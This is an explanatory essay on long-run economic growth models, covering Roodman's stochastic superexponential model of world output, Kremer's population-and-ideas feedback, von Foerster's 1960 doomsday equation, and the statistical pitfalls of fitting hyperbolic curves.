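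The opposite signs for population and human capital represent parents who, as technology advances, have fewer children and spend more on educating each one.

Roodman ran this model twice, with population starting at 1 both times. The other three inputs started at 0.03117 in one run and 0.03107 in the other, a difference of about 0.3%. With the higher value, the economy hardly changed for a very long time and then exploded around 1800. In the other run, reinvestment could not keep up with depreciation, and the economy remained in a poverty trap. Roodman chose the higher value to produce a date near the Industrial Revolution, so the date is not evidence for the model. The runs show that one fixed set of rules can produce millennia of near-stagnation followed by an explosion, and that a tiny difference in starting values can determine whether the explosion happens.

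### Why steady growth is hard to produce

In this model steady positive growth almost never arises, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose every input grows at a constant rate. For capital to do so, the output invested in it each year must stay in proportion to the existing stock, so capital has to grow at the same rate as output. The same is true of population and human capital, apart from the small effects of technology on each, which cancel out. These three inputs together contribute 0.9 times their growth rate to output growth, and technology contributes the rest:

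growth of y = growth of A + 0.9 × growth of y

Output must therefore grow ten times as fast as technology. But technology grows steadily only if output grows 1−φ times as fast as technology, where φ is now the returns parameter for research. Both conditions can hold only if 1−φ = 10, or φ = −9. At any other value, the only constant growth rate that reinvestment can sustain is zero.

Even zero growth is unstable when φ is above −9, because a small push upward starts an acceleration and a small push downward starts a decline. Economists say a model has a knife-edge when it needs one exact value, and Davidson reports that many models of steady growth have the same problem.

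Solow and Trevor Swan's standard model avoids it by leaving technology and labour outside the loop. Only capital responds to output, while the modeller assumes constant growth rates for the other two. If capital has an exponent of 0.3 and labour 0.7, capital and output settle at the same growth rate, and

growth of y = (growth of A)/0.7 + growth of labour

If technology grows by 1.4% a year and labour by 1%, output grows by 3%. The model explains how capital adjusts to that rate, but output growth is steady because the model assumes steady growth in technology and labour. Roodman sees this assumption as a kind of humility by Solow and Swan, who were trying to explain a few stable decades. It is much harder to defend over ten thousand years, because population and technology depended on what the economy could produce.

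Davidson found one serious attempt to get steady growth without a knife-edge condition. In a 2020 model by Pietro Peretto, increasing returns to research would make growth accelerate, but they also attract new firms, which spread research spending more thinly. Market incentives create just enough firms to keep growth constant. Davidson finds it implausible that the number of firms would have to grow faster than the population, and that a law against new firms would send output to infinity. Still, the model made him think exponential long-run growth was slightly more likely, since some other balancing force might exist.

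Measured returns to research are poor, but not poor enough to stop acceleration in Roodman's model. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that each further gain in American productivity takes more research than the last. Roodman adapted their calculation for 1930–2015 to his own model and obtained a φ of about −3, well above the threshold of −9. With a φ of −3, each doubling of technology cuts the percentage improvement from a given amount of spending to a sixteenth of its previous value.

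The threshold of −9 depends on giving natural resources an exponent of only 0.1. With an exponent of one third, the threshold would be −2, and the estimate of −3 would be too low for growth to accelerate. One third suits a farming economy better than the modern United States, where the estimate comes from. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about ancient growth, for which nobody has measured φ.

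### From many inputs to one equation

Roodman wants to fit a model to GWP alone, although his theory has several inputs. He justifies this by arguing that the inputs move together as an explosion approaches.

A simplified case shows how this happens. Combine capital, population and human capital into one input K, leave out fixed resources, and let output be A × K. Depreciation can also go, because a loss of 2% or 3% a year hardly matters once growth is very fast. Technology then gains s_A × A^φ × y each year, and K gains s_K × y. Dividing the second by the first, output cancels:

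gain in K for each unit gained in A = (s_K/s_A) × A^(−φ)

This ties K to technology. If φ is below 1, K becomes proportional to A^(1−φ) as technology advances, wherever the two started. Output, being A × K, becomes proportional to A^(2−φ). Meanwhile K grows at the rate s_K × y/K, which is just s_K × A. So growth rates are proportional to technology, technology is a fixed power of output, and the whole system follows the one-variable equation with

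B = 1/(2−φ)

Roodman uses matrix algebra to extend the argument to any number of inputs, and shows that all the inputs that explode do so at the same moment. For the case with constant returns he derives the approximation φ ≈ 2B − 1/(2B), which is very close to the formula above when φ is near zero. His preferred B of 0.55 then implies a φ of 0.20, with a standard error of 0.18. This means returns were roughly constant, with a given amount of output yielding about the same absolute improvement in technology throughout the period. If φ had always been −3, B would be only 0.15 to 0.2.

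This reasoning applies near an explosion, but most of Roodman's observations come from the long period when incomes were close to subsistence. Kremer showed that a Malthusian economy also reduces to a single equation, but with a different B. When φ is zero, B is 0.67 or 0.9 in the Malthusian table and 0.5 near an explosion. The values differ because Kremer lets population respond immediately, while inputs that build up gradually lag further behind output as growth speeds up. The theory therefore supports a positive B throughout history, but not a constant one. Converting a B of 0.55 with the Malthusian formula would give a φ of about −0.35 or −3.5, depending on land's share, so the finding of constant returns to research is fragile. Roodman warns that a one-variable model may not be able to reproduce both the long stagnation and the recent takeoff.

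A feedback loop need not lead to infinity either. Kremer and Roodman both build on Ronald Lee's 1988 model, but they make growth rates depend on powers of population and technology, where Lee used logarithms. In a one-variable version of Lee's model, each doubling of output adds a fixed number of percentage points to growth. If it adds half a point, output must double 54 times for growth to rise from 3% to 30%, compared with fewer than seven times in the power version when B is 0.5. With logarithms, the growth rate rises exponentially over time, so output never becomes infinite. With Kremer's switch to powers, output again becomes infinite at a finite date. The explosion date therefore depends on a choice of mathematical form that isn't determined by the basic story about people and ideas.

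### The demographic transition

The main theoretical objection to extrapolating the loop is that extra output no longer increases the population, though it still makes people richer and better educated. Since about 1880, people in developed countries have had fewer children as they have become richer. Global fertility later fell too, from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in 2015–20.

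Kremer's fuller model predicts such a change. Population takes time to respond to income, so when technology speeds up, population falls behind and income starts to rise. At first this makes population grow faster. But population growth has a limit, and once technology grows too fast for population to keep up, incomes rise quickly. Based on evidence on fertility, Kremer assumes that families choose to have fewer children once their income passes a certain level, so the higher incomes that the loop produces end it by slowing population growth.

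What happens next depends on φ. In a semi-endogenous growth model, φ is below 1 and population no longer follows output. The growth rate of technology is g × P/A^(1−φ), which is constant only if A^(1−φ) grows as fast as the population. With population growing at a rate n,

growth rate of A = n/(1−φ)

The same research equation can describe both eras. With a φ of 0.5, B is 0.83 or more when population follows output, and growth accelerates. When population instead grows at a constant 1% a year, technology grows at a constant 2%. Kremer used both eras to estimate research returns. He assumed that technology grows by 2% a year and population by 1% in the modern period, and that B was about 1 before it. These assumptions gave a φ of 0.4, with research output rising slightly more than in proportion to the number of people.

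In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (2001), Jones fitted a model of this type to estimates of population and income from 25,000 BCE onwards. The model reproduces thousands of years in which population grew but living standards hardly did, followed by a dramatic rise in living standards within two centuries. The loop between people and ideas is central to his account, but so are better institutions for encouraging innovation, such as property rights. The loop alone may not explain the size and timing of the takeoff.

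Acceleration in Roodman's example depends heavily on how population responds to output. The example includes a small shift from larger families to better-educated ones, with a tenfold improvement in technology reducing the number of people that a given output adds by only about a fifth. If population instead grows independently of output, the threshold for acceleration rises from −9 to about −1.6. The estimate of −3 for the modern United States is then too low to sustain acceleration, and long-run growth depends on population growth, as in Jones's model.

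This supports Davidson's view that falling returns to research did not end the acceleration by themselves. He argues that growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if population had still responded to output, and that the demographic transition would have ended the acceleration even with much better returns to research. The second claim is less secure in Roodman's model. At its illustrative φ of −0.5, growth accelerates even without a contribution from population, because machines and education can still build up.

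Semi-endogenous models predict a gradual slowdown this century. If φ is 0.5 and population stops growing when technology is advancing at 2% a year, that rate falls to 1% after 100 years and 0.5% after 300. Technology keeps improving, but more slowly, because the same number of researchers faces harder and harder problems. Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that models of this kind explain the recent period of steady growth.

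### Roodman's reply

Roodman accepts that population is the most plausible source of steady growth, but points out that population growth has not been steady. In the United States it fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about the same rate. If population growth determined technological growth, this fourfold fall should have visibly slowed income growth.

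The reply is a reasonable objection to the simplest version of the theory. However, ideas cross borders, so American population growth is a poor measure of how fast the number of potential inventors is rising. World population growth instead rose for most of the period, from about 0.6% a year in the early nineteenth century to 2% in the 1960s. That doesn't explain steady growth either, since on its own it should have made technology advance faster.

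Defenders of the theory can answer that growth depends on the number of researchers, not the number of people. Davidson notes that the number of researchers has grown exponentially over the past 80 years while frontier income has grown at a constant rate. The number of researchers can grow faster than the population if a larger share of people go into research, but that share can't rise forever. On this account, growth was steady over the last two centuries because a rising share of researchers offset slower population growth, which looks more like a coincidence than a law.

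Roodman and Davidson both suspect that the steady period may be temporary, either an interruption in a longer acceleration or a transition to slower growth. Davidson thinks slower growth is more likely by default, because the acceleration needed a workforce that grew with output. He would not trust a projection from the years when the two grew together unless something restores that link, which AI systems that could replace human workers might do.

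## Fits from 1960 to 1993 and what their statistics left out

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted the hyperbolic equation to population data in *Doomsday* (1960), more than thirty years before Kremer derived it from people and ideas. They started from biology, where researchers usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. This gives an S-shaped curve that levels off, which describes fruit flies in milk bottles reasonably well. But humans can communicate and work together against their environment, so they supposed that a larger human population might grow faster. They made the growth rate proportional to population raised to the power 1/k, which is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1/k.

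They collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and the 1950s, after discarding any that seemed to copy others. They then used least squares, a method that picks the curve with the smallest total of squared gaps between curve and data, and obtained

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The scale effect is therefore 1.01. The data typically differed from the curve by about 7%, and the reported margins of error were 5.5 years for the date and 0.009 for k.

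On this curve, each doubling takes about half the time that remains. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, the population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960, and the formula implied that this doubling time would shrink to five years in 2016 and to only six months as 2025 ended. 2026.87 falls in mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke.

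It is less clear how seriously von Foerster meant the rest. The historian Alan MacEachern, who went through von Foerster's papers for *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026), notes that he had trained as a magician, always defended the article in print as if he were serious, and never wrote about population again. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with him. Rocha says von Foerster wanted people to act on population growth before finite resources forced them to, and that his larger point was that past data can't predict a system that adapts. The paper partly supports this account. Its forecast holds only if population keeps growing as before, and it ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat" to hold numbers steady, which in 1960 would have meant cutting the birth rate by about half.

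### How the forecast turned out

World population is now around 8.3 billion (DeGeurin, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, 2026). Roodman notes that its growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level (Mapping Ignorance, *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday*, 2026). That is roughly the cut that von Foerster and his co-authors thought necessary.

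The next table compares the formula with United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

| Year | Formula | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |

For three decades, the world had more people than the formula predicted. Stuart Umpleby's website lists follow-ups in *Science*, including "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). MacEachern says population fell behind the prediction in about 1993, but *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the divergence from the late 1970s.

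One way to reconcile the two dates is to separate the level of population from its growth. Population grew a little under 2% a year during the 1980s, less than the roughly 2.4% the formula required, but it had started the decade about a tenth above the curve and took years to fall back to it. Anyone who checked only the level would have thought, for a decade or more after the acceleration stopped, that the equation still worked.

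### Later curves and their dates

Roodman lists later fits of similar curves to population or output by Kapitza (1996), Johansen and Sornette (2001), Varfolomeyev and Gurevich (2001), Korotayev (2007) and Dolgonosov (2016). These authors typically solved the growth equation, then fitted the solution to the level of population or GWP at each date. Roodman complains that they do not describe their methods precisely and apparently report no standard errors, the usual measure of how far an estimate might be off by chance. Dolgonosov, like Johansen and Sornette, took his data from De Long, so their output figures depend on the incomes he inferred from population growth.

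Korotayev's approach appears in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012), which fits world output from 1 CE to 1973. The best curve, in billions of 1990 dollars, is

output = 17,749,573 / (2006 − year)²

The square corresponds to B = 0.5. The paper also finds that a curve without the square (B = 1) fits only slightly less well. Doubling the scale effect therefore changed the fit little, although it greatly changes how growth accelerates. The explosion date in this formula has also passed. For 2000, the formula gives about $490 trillion, compared with $36.8 trillion in Roodman's series.

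Fits to population data give different dates for the singularity. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) confirms the hyperbolic pattern in past data but moves the singularity to 2030, and predicts a population peak then instead of an explosion. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, also arrives at 2030, but finds that early growth was exponential and became hyperbolic only around 1700. *Hominid evolution* (2010) uses the same formula with a date of about 2040 and reports good agreement with data before 2000. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, even a date around 2100 fits reasonably well if k is increased to 1.17. Von Foerster's margin of 5.5 years covers only the 2030 date.

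### Why a high R-squared says little

Researchers often judge such curves by R-squared, the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, with 1 meaning a perfect fit. A high R-squared is easy to get when the series rises steeply. The output formula above is an example, and the table compares it with Roodman's GWP series, in billions of 1990 dollars.

| Year | Formula | Roodman's series |
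|---|---|---|
| 1 CE | 4.4 | 78 |
| 1500 | 69 | 274 |
| 1820 | 513 | 741 |
| 1950 | 5,660 | 5,318 |

R-squared for these four points is 0.99, yet the formula is too low by a factor of eighteen in 1 CE and a factor of four in 1500. Almost all the variation in dollars comes from the last point, so a curve that roughly fits 1950 has a high R-squared even if it fits the earlier points badly.

Taking logarithms removes that problem, because a factor of two then counts equally at every date, but it doesn't help much in choosing the explosion date. De Long quotes world populations of 170 million in 1 CE, 265 million in 1000, 425 million in 1500, 720 million in 1750, 1.2 billion in 1850, 1.8 billion in 1900 and 2.5 billion in 1950. The next table shows the results of fixing the explosion date in advance and then fitting the best straight line to the logarithm of population against the logarithm of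 the years remaining until that date.

| Explosion date chosen | R-squared | Implied B |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.993 | 1.31 |
| 2027 | 0.990 | 1.18 |
| 2050 | 0.985 | 1.10 |
| 2100 | 0.973 | 0.97 |
| 2200 | 0.952 | 0.82 |

Every chosen date gives an R-squared above 0.95, and the year with the highest value has already passed. Even ordinary exponential growth, which describes this series very badly, has an R-squared of 0.78. Population and closeness to the chosen date both rise throughout, so they are bound to be strongly correlated.

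Choosing the date by eye makes the statistics even less informative. Roodman thinks von Foerster and his co-authors probably chose the date somewhat informally and then fitted the straight line with that date fixed, although the paper reports least-squares values for all three constants. If he is right, the margin of 0.009 on k describes how well the line fits for a fixed date and leaves out most of the uncertainty. In the table above, k (1/B) goes from 0.76 to 1.23 as the date changes.

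The researcher also chooses which period to fit. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* describes the standard practice as fitting a selected equation over a subjectively chosen period. The output curve that ends in 1973, for example, leaves out the slower growth that followed.

### Kremer's regression

Kremer used population growth rates instead of levels. He calculated the average yearly rate between each pair of neighbouring observations and examined how it depended on population at the start of the interval. The examples below use population figures Kremer collected, as listed in the data for *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, and De Long's figures for the last two intervals.

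| Interval | Population at the start (millions) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5000–4000 BCE | 5 | 0.03% |
| 1000–500 BCE | 50 | 0.14% |
| 200–400 CE | 190 | 0% |
| 1000–1100 | 265 | 0.19% |
| 1750–1850 | 720 | 0.51% |
| 1850–1950 | 1,200 | 0.74% |

Growth generally rises with population, but with large exceptions. The zero growth for 200–400 CE is a clear failure of the prediction in Kremer's regression. It would be hard to notice on a graph of population levels, because the population of 190 million is close to any smooth curve through that period.

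Kremer fitted the relation by nonlinear least squares, using data from a million years ago to 1960, just before the worldwide fall in fertility. Roodman reports the estimate of B as 1.22, with a standard error of 0.112. At that value, doubling the population multiplies its growth rate by 2.3. The simplest version of Kremer's theory predicts a B of exactly 1, which is almost two standard errors lower, so the data are only just compatible with it. Another of his specifications gives 1.03, much closer to 1.

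A regression on growth has advantages over fitting a curve to levels. It tests how well an equation predicts each observation from the one before, so an equation doesn't fit better merely because it reproduces a large modern population that was already large a decade earlier. It also avoids counting the same shock repeatedly. If a plague leaves the population 20% below the curve, the population may stay below it for centuries, and a fit to levels counts the gap at each of those dates as a new error. In a regression on growth, the plague mainly affects the interval in which it happened.

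Kremer's regression estimates B and the overall pace directly. Together they determine the explosion date, so he also had no need to choose one. Exponential growth is the case B = 0, so the regression tests it, and the standard error of 0.112 is small enough to reject it decisively.

Kremer's standard error is about twelve times von Foerster's margin on k. Some of that difference comes from the data, since Kremer's series is much longer and its early figures are very uncertain. But von Foerster's margin was too narrow to be believable, given that his population figure for 1 CE might be wrong by half. A method that doesn't treat two dozen points on a slowly rising trend as independent observations should also give a wider margin.

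### What an error term has to specify

No growth equation matches history exactly, so researchers add an error term to cover the difference. If the errors are unrestricted, any equation can fit any data. For example, constant growth of 0.05% a year can reproduce the whole history of population if the errors are slightly negative for most of antiquity and large and positive after 1800.

To reject that explanation, a researcher has to state how large the errors usually are and whether one error makes another more likely. If errors are small and independent, two centuries of large positive ones would be extremely unlikely. An equation with a positive B fits the data with smaller and less regular errors, so the data are more probable under it. This kind of comparison is the basis of maximum likelihood, the method of choosing the parameter values that make the observed data most probable.

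Least squares rests on assumptions, even if they are unstated. It is equivalent to maximum likelihood if the errors are independent, normally distributed and have the same spread at every observation. For a curve fitted to output in dollars, equal spread implies that an error of $300 billion was as likely in 1 CE, when the whole world produced $78 billion, as in 1950. For a curve fitted to logarithms of population, independence implies that a population 7% above the curve at one date is no more likely than otherwise to be above it at the next. Neither assumption is plausible. Kremer's assumption that errors in growth rates are independent is much better.

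### How early shocks change later growth

Roodman objects that the assumptions about errors in Kremer's regression can't hold for intervals of different lengths at once. Almost all the gaps between Kremer's dates are multiples of five years, so we can start with a model of five-year growth and see what it implies for ten years.

Let B be 1 to keep the algebra short, and measure growth in logarithms so that growth in successive periods adds up. If population starts at y₀ and independent random shocks e₁ and e₂ arrive in the two periods, then

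growth in the first five years = s × y₀ + e₁

growth in the second five years = s × y₁ + e₂

Here y₁ is the population after five years, which equals y₀ × exp(s × y₀ + e₁). Substituting for y₁ and adding gives

growth over ten years = s × y₀ + s × y₀ × exp(s × y₀ + e₁) + e₁ + e₂

The first shock changes growth when it arrives and also changes the population that determines growth in the next five years. Kremer's method instead treats growth over ten years as a function of y₀ plus a single error whose spread doesn't depend on y₀. That would be correct if B were zero, because the middle term would then be a constant and e₁ + e₂ would be a larger independent shock. When B is above zero, the five-year and ten-year models are inconsistent with each other.

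To see the effect, suppose y₀ is 1, growth without shocks is 20% in the first period, and each shock adds or subtracts 10 percentage points with equal probability. (These are logarithmic percentages, which differ slightly from ordinary ones.) The table gives total growth over both periods.

| First shock | Second shock | Total growth if B = 0 | Total growth if B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | +10 | 60% | 67.0% |
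| +10 | −10 | 40% | 47.0% |
| −10 | +10 | 40% | 42.1% |
| −10 | −10 | 20% | 22.1% |
| none | none | 40% | 44.4% |

With constant growth, the order of good and bad luck makes no difference. With B = 1, good luck followed by bad leaves the population larger than bad luck followed by good, because the early gain speeds up growth in the second period. The range between the best and worst outcomes also widens, from 40 points to 44.9. Doubling the starting population widens it to 52 points, although the shocks are no bigger. Kremer's method therefore wrongly assumes that the error over the longer interval has the same spread at every population level.

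The last row shows a related problem that arises even without shocks. Kremer's regression uses population at the start of each interval, but population and its growth rate both keep rising within the interval. Doubling the initial 20% gives 40%, whereas the model gives 44.4%.

World population has never come close to growing 20% in five years, and over a typical five-year period the feedback is tiny. But at 0.04% a year, about the average rate between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, population grows 20% in 500 years, and many of the ancient observations are at least that far apart. The contradiction therefore matters most for the periods with the sparsest data.

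Over many periods, early luck can compound until one possible history takes off thousands of years before another. The distribution of outcomes then has a fat upper tail, which means that very high values are much more common than in a bell curve. Roodman thinks that Kremer's method probably uses a thin-tailed model for such a process. If so, its standard errors are unreliable, and it would be a poor guide to the probability of an early or late explosion, which depends on those extreme histories.

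Roodman shrinks the model's time step towards zero, so that shocks arrive continuously and one rule determines the distribution of growth over a gap of any length. A researcher could instead work out what the five-year model implies for each longer gap, but the algebra gets more complicated with every step. Five years is also an arbitrary choice, since a model with yearly shocks would imply a different distribution of five-year growth.

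## The diffusion model step by step

Roodman's model has four parameters. Three of them appear in the growth equation from the opening section, extended by one term for depreciation:

dy = (s × y^(1+B) + δ × y) dt

Here dy is the change in output over a very short time dt. The term with s represents reinvestment. The term with δ (delta) changes output by a fixed percentage a year, and a negative δ means depreciation. Dividing both sides by y gives a growth rate of s × y^B + δ.

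If δ is negative and B is above zero, the two terms cancel at one level of output:

threshold = (−δ/s)^(1/B)

Below the threshold, depreciation exceeds reinvestment, so output shrinks. This reduces reinvestment further, and output decays towards zero without reaching it. Above the threshold, output grows at an increasing rate and becomes infinite at a finite date. The simulated economy with several inputs had the same two possible outcomes.

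In the preferred fit, the threshold is $69 million a year, enough to keep about 170,000 people at subsistence. The world economy in 10,000 BCE was 23 times that size.

### Adding shocks

The random part of the model comes from a Wiener process, which is a random walk in continuous time. Its change over t years is drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and variance t, and changes in separate periods are independent. The variances of independent draws add, so the sum of ten yearly changes has the same distribution as one ten-year change. The standard deviation grows with the square root of time, so a typical change over a century is ten times a typical change over a year.

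Ordinary calculus can't handle a path this jagged, with jumps in direction at every scale. Kiyosi Itô worked out the rules of calculus for such paths in the mid-twentieth century. Roodman compares the problem to an apple falling on a planet whose gravity fluctuates at random. Nobody can predict exactly when the apple will land, but Itô's rules give the probability distribution of its landing time.

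With the Wiener process W included, the equation for output becomes

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

The capital Y shows that output is now random. The part multiplied by dt is the drift, or the systematic part of the change in output, and σ (sigma) sets the size of the shocks. The square root is the geometric mean of the two powers of Y in the drift, and it simplifies to Y^(1+B/2). Roodman calls this model the superexponential diffusion.

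Dividing by Y again gives the growth rate. Over a short period, its trend is s × Y^B + δ, and a typical shock to a year's growth is σ × Y^(B/2). Both increase as the economy grows, but the shocks increase more slowly.

### Two histories from one start

The simplest way to simulate the model is the Euler–Maruyama method, which replaces dt with a short but finite step Δt:

new Y = Y + (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) × Δt + σ × Y^(1+B/2) × √Δt × z

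At each step, the computer draws z from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The examples in this section use the values from the preferred fit, which are s = 0.000147, B = 0.552, δ = −0.0000337 and σ = 0.00457, with output in billions of 1990 dollars.

To work through the model by hand, we can start at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE and take steps of a thousand years. In the first step, reinvestment adds 19.1%, depreciation subtracts 3.4%, and a typical shock adds or subtracts 16.5%. If one history has a positive shock in the first millennium (z = 1) and another has a negative one (z = −1), the first grows by 32% and the second shrinks by just under 1%. We then set all later shocks to zero in both histories (z = 0).

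| Years elapsed | Good first millennium ($ billion) | Bad first millennium ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.11 | 1.59 |
| 2,000 | 2.51 | 1.84 |
| 3,000 | 3.04 | 2.15 |
| 4,000 | 3.77 | 2.56 |
| 5,000 | 4.79 | 3.11 |

The unlucky history takes until year 3,000 to pass the level that the lucky one reached in year 1,000. The relative gap also widens from 33% to 54%, even though both histories have identical luck after the first step.

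Thousand-year steps are too long to be accurate, because they leave out the extra growth that each year's growth causes within the step. Solving the smooth equation exactly from year 1,000 onwards puts the explosion around 160 BCE in the lucky history and in the early sixteenth century in the unlucky one, a difference of about 1,700 years caused by one millennium of good or bad luck.

In a full simulation, the shocks never stop. Roodman shows twenty sample paths, all starting from the actual output of 10,000 BCE. One explodes by 3000 BCE, while others have not exploded by 5000 CE. He imagines that in the path that exploded early, someone invented the wheel a thousand years sooner and further inventions followed from it.

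A simulation with finite steps never reaches infinity. Its numbers grow until the computer can't store them, and the researcher has to choose a ceiling, so Roodman needed a formula to study explosions exactly.

### A change of variable

In the opening section, taking y^(−B) turned a curve that rises to infinity into a straight line that falls to zero. Roodman applies the same transformation to the random model by defining X = Y^(−B). A large economy has a small X, and output becomes infinite when X reaches zero.

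With ordinary calculus, the chain rule would be enough to find the equation for X. Itô's version adds a correction:

dX = f′(Y) dY + ½ f″(Y) (dY)²

Here f(Y) is Y^(−B). In ordinary calculus (dY)² is too small to matter, but a Wiener process moves so much in a short time that (dW)² counts as dt. So (dY)² equals σ² × Y^(2+B) dt. The derivatives are f′ = −B × Y^(−B−1) and f″ = B(B+1) × Y^(−B−2). After substitution, almost all the powers of Y cancel:

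- The reinvestment term becomes −sB.
- The depreciation term becomes −δB × X.
- The correction becomes σ²B(B+1)/2.
- The shock becomes σB × √X dW. (Its sign changes too, but that makes no difference because the shocks are symmetric.)

Collecting the terms gives

dX = (bX + c) dt + √(2aX) dW

| Constant | Value in terms of the four parameters | Effect on X |
|---|---|---|
| a | σ²B²/2 | Sets the strength of the shocks |
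| b | −δB | Pushes X away from zero if there is depreciation |
| c | −sB + σ²B(B+1)/2 | Pushes X steadily towards zero if reinvestment is strong enough |

William Feller studied this process in 1951. In finance it is called the Cox-Ingersoll-Ross process, after three economists who used it in 1985 to model interest rates. They assumed a negative b and a positive c, which pull the interest rate back towards a normal level. Roodman's estimates have the opposite signs, so X tends to move away from its balance point, either down to zero (explosion) or up without limit (decay).

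The link to Feller's process also shows that the model makes mathematical sense. The standard theorems do not guarantee that an equation of this kind has a unique solution when drift rises more than proportionally with output. But Feller's process does have a unique solution, and every path of X translates directly into a path of output.

### Exact probabilities for gaps of any length

Unlike most equations with random shocks, Feller's process has a known formula for the distribution of outcomes after a given time. Without such a formula, a researcher must usually simulate thousands of paths for each trial set of parameters to fit the equation.

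The formula uses two new quantities. The first is a rescaled clock, T = (1 − e^(−bt))/b, which is close to t for short periods and runs slower later if b is positive. The second is

λ = X₀/(aT)

where X₀ is the starting value of X. This measures how far the economy is from exploding, relative to the shocks it could have received in the time available. It is enormous at first and falls as time passes. With k = 1 − c/a, the probability density of the rescaled outcome x = X × e^(−bt)/(aT) is

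∑ g(λ; m+k+1) × g(x; m+1), summed over m = 0, 1, 2, …

The function g(z; n) = e^(−z) × z^(n−1)/Γ(n) is the gamma density, a standard lopsided bell curve for positive numbers, where the gamma function Γ extends factorials to fractions. The distribution is a weighted sum of gamma curves, and the starting point and elapsed time determine the weights. The weights add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that output has already exploded.

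The formula works equally well for the 5,000 years between the first two observations in Roodman's series and the nine years between the last two. He uses it to calculate the probability of each observation given the one before it, then estimates the four parameters by maximum likelihood.

Roodman tested how much this improves on a regression like Kremer's. He generated 10,000 artificial histories with a true B of 0.552, using steps of 0.1 years and stopping each one at $100 trillion or after 25,000 years. He sampled each history at 36 dates spaced like those in the real data. He discarded histories that ended lower than they began, because both methods tend to fail on those.

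| Method | Standard deviation of the estimates of B | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on growth rates | 0.136 | +0.019 |
| Maximum likelihood with the diffusion | 0.050 | −0.001 |

The maximum likelihood estimates varied little more than a third as much. Roodman accepts that theory guaranteed that maximum likelihood would do better, since he generated the histories with the same model he then fitted. The test measures how much precision the method adds if the model is right, but real history may not follow the model.

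### What happens when output reaches infinity

Since the model allows X to reach zero, it needs a rule for what happens next. If the boundary is absorbing, X stays at zero, so an explosion is permanent. If it is reflecting, X leaves zero at once and output comes back down from infinity. This is hard to picture as an economic event, but in terms of probabilities it means that no history stays infinite.

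The parameters largely determine which rule makes sense. At zero, the shocks and the bX term both vanish, leaving only the constant push c.

| Size of c | What can happen at X = 0 |
|---|---|
| Zero or negative | X can reach zero and nothing pushes it back, so the boundary must be absorbing |
| Between 0 and a | X can reach zero, and the boundary can be absorbing or reflecting |
| a or more | X never reaches zero, so output never explodes |

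*Quantization Under the Real-world Measure* (2018), a paper on valuing long-dated financial contracts, gives the same three cases for a closely related process. Financial modellers generally want models in which interest rates or default risks can recover from zero. For example, *Time-changed CIR default intensities with two-sided mean-reverting jumps* (2014) rules out absorption by assumption.

In the middle case, the boundary can also be sticky, meaning that X leaves zero after every visit but returns so often that it spends a measurable amount of time there. *Sticky Feller diffusions* (Peskir and Roodman, 2023) derlived an exact formula for this behaviour, with absorption and instant reflection as its two extremes. *Sticky CIR process with potential* (2026) later gave a separate construction for the interest-rate version. The model of world output doesn't require a sticky boundary, because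 c is about −23 times a in the preferred fit. Roodman tried both absorbing and reflecting boundaries and kept the one that fitted better, but only absorption is plausible with c so far below zero.

The last row of the table is more interesting than it looks, because it shows that large enough shocks can prevent explosion altogether. In terms of the original parameters, c is at least a when σ²/2 is at least s. The reason is that equal percentage gains and losses don't cancel. An economy that grows by 50% and then shrinks by 50% ends up 25% smaller. By Itô's rule, the logarithm of output has an average growth rate of

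(s − σ²/2) × Y^B + δ

so volatility works against reinvestment. If σ²/2 exceeded s, larger economies would typically grow more slowly than smaller ones, even with a positive B.

Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable, and this was mathematically possible. However, his estimate of s is about 14 times σ²/2, so shocks would have to be nearly four times as large to rule out explosion. At their estimated size, they mostly delay it. Without shocks, an economy starting at $1.6 billion would explode in about the fifth century CE, whereas the median explosion date with shocks is 1527.

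### The probability of never exploding

The missing weight in the exact distribution gives the probability of explosion by any date. Let F(λ; k) be the probability that a gamma-distributed number with shape k is below λ. Such a number has mean k and standard deviation √k. Then

probability of no explosion by time t = F(λ; k)

To find the probability that output never explodes, we let t grow without limit. If b is positive, the rescaled clock T never gets past 1/b, so λ never falls below bX₀/a. This gives

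probability of never exploding = F(Y₀^(−B) × b/a; k)

Y₀^(−B) is the starting distance from infinity, which shrinks as the initial economy gets larger. The ratio b/a equals −2δ/(σ²B), so it measures depreciation relative to the strength of the shocks. Stronger depreciation raises the probability of never exploding. The shape k equals (2s/σ² − 1)/B and measures reinvestment relative to the shocks. Stronger reinvestment raises k, which makes the gamma-distributed number less likely to be below λ.

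In the preferred fit, k is 23.8. The next table applies the formula to different starting points.

| Starting output | Final value of λ | Probability of never exploding |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 30.6 | 91% |
| $69 million (the threshold) | 25.6 | 67% |
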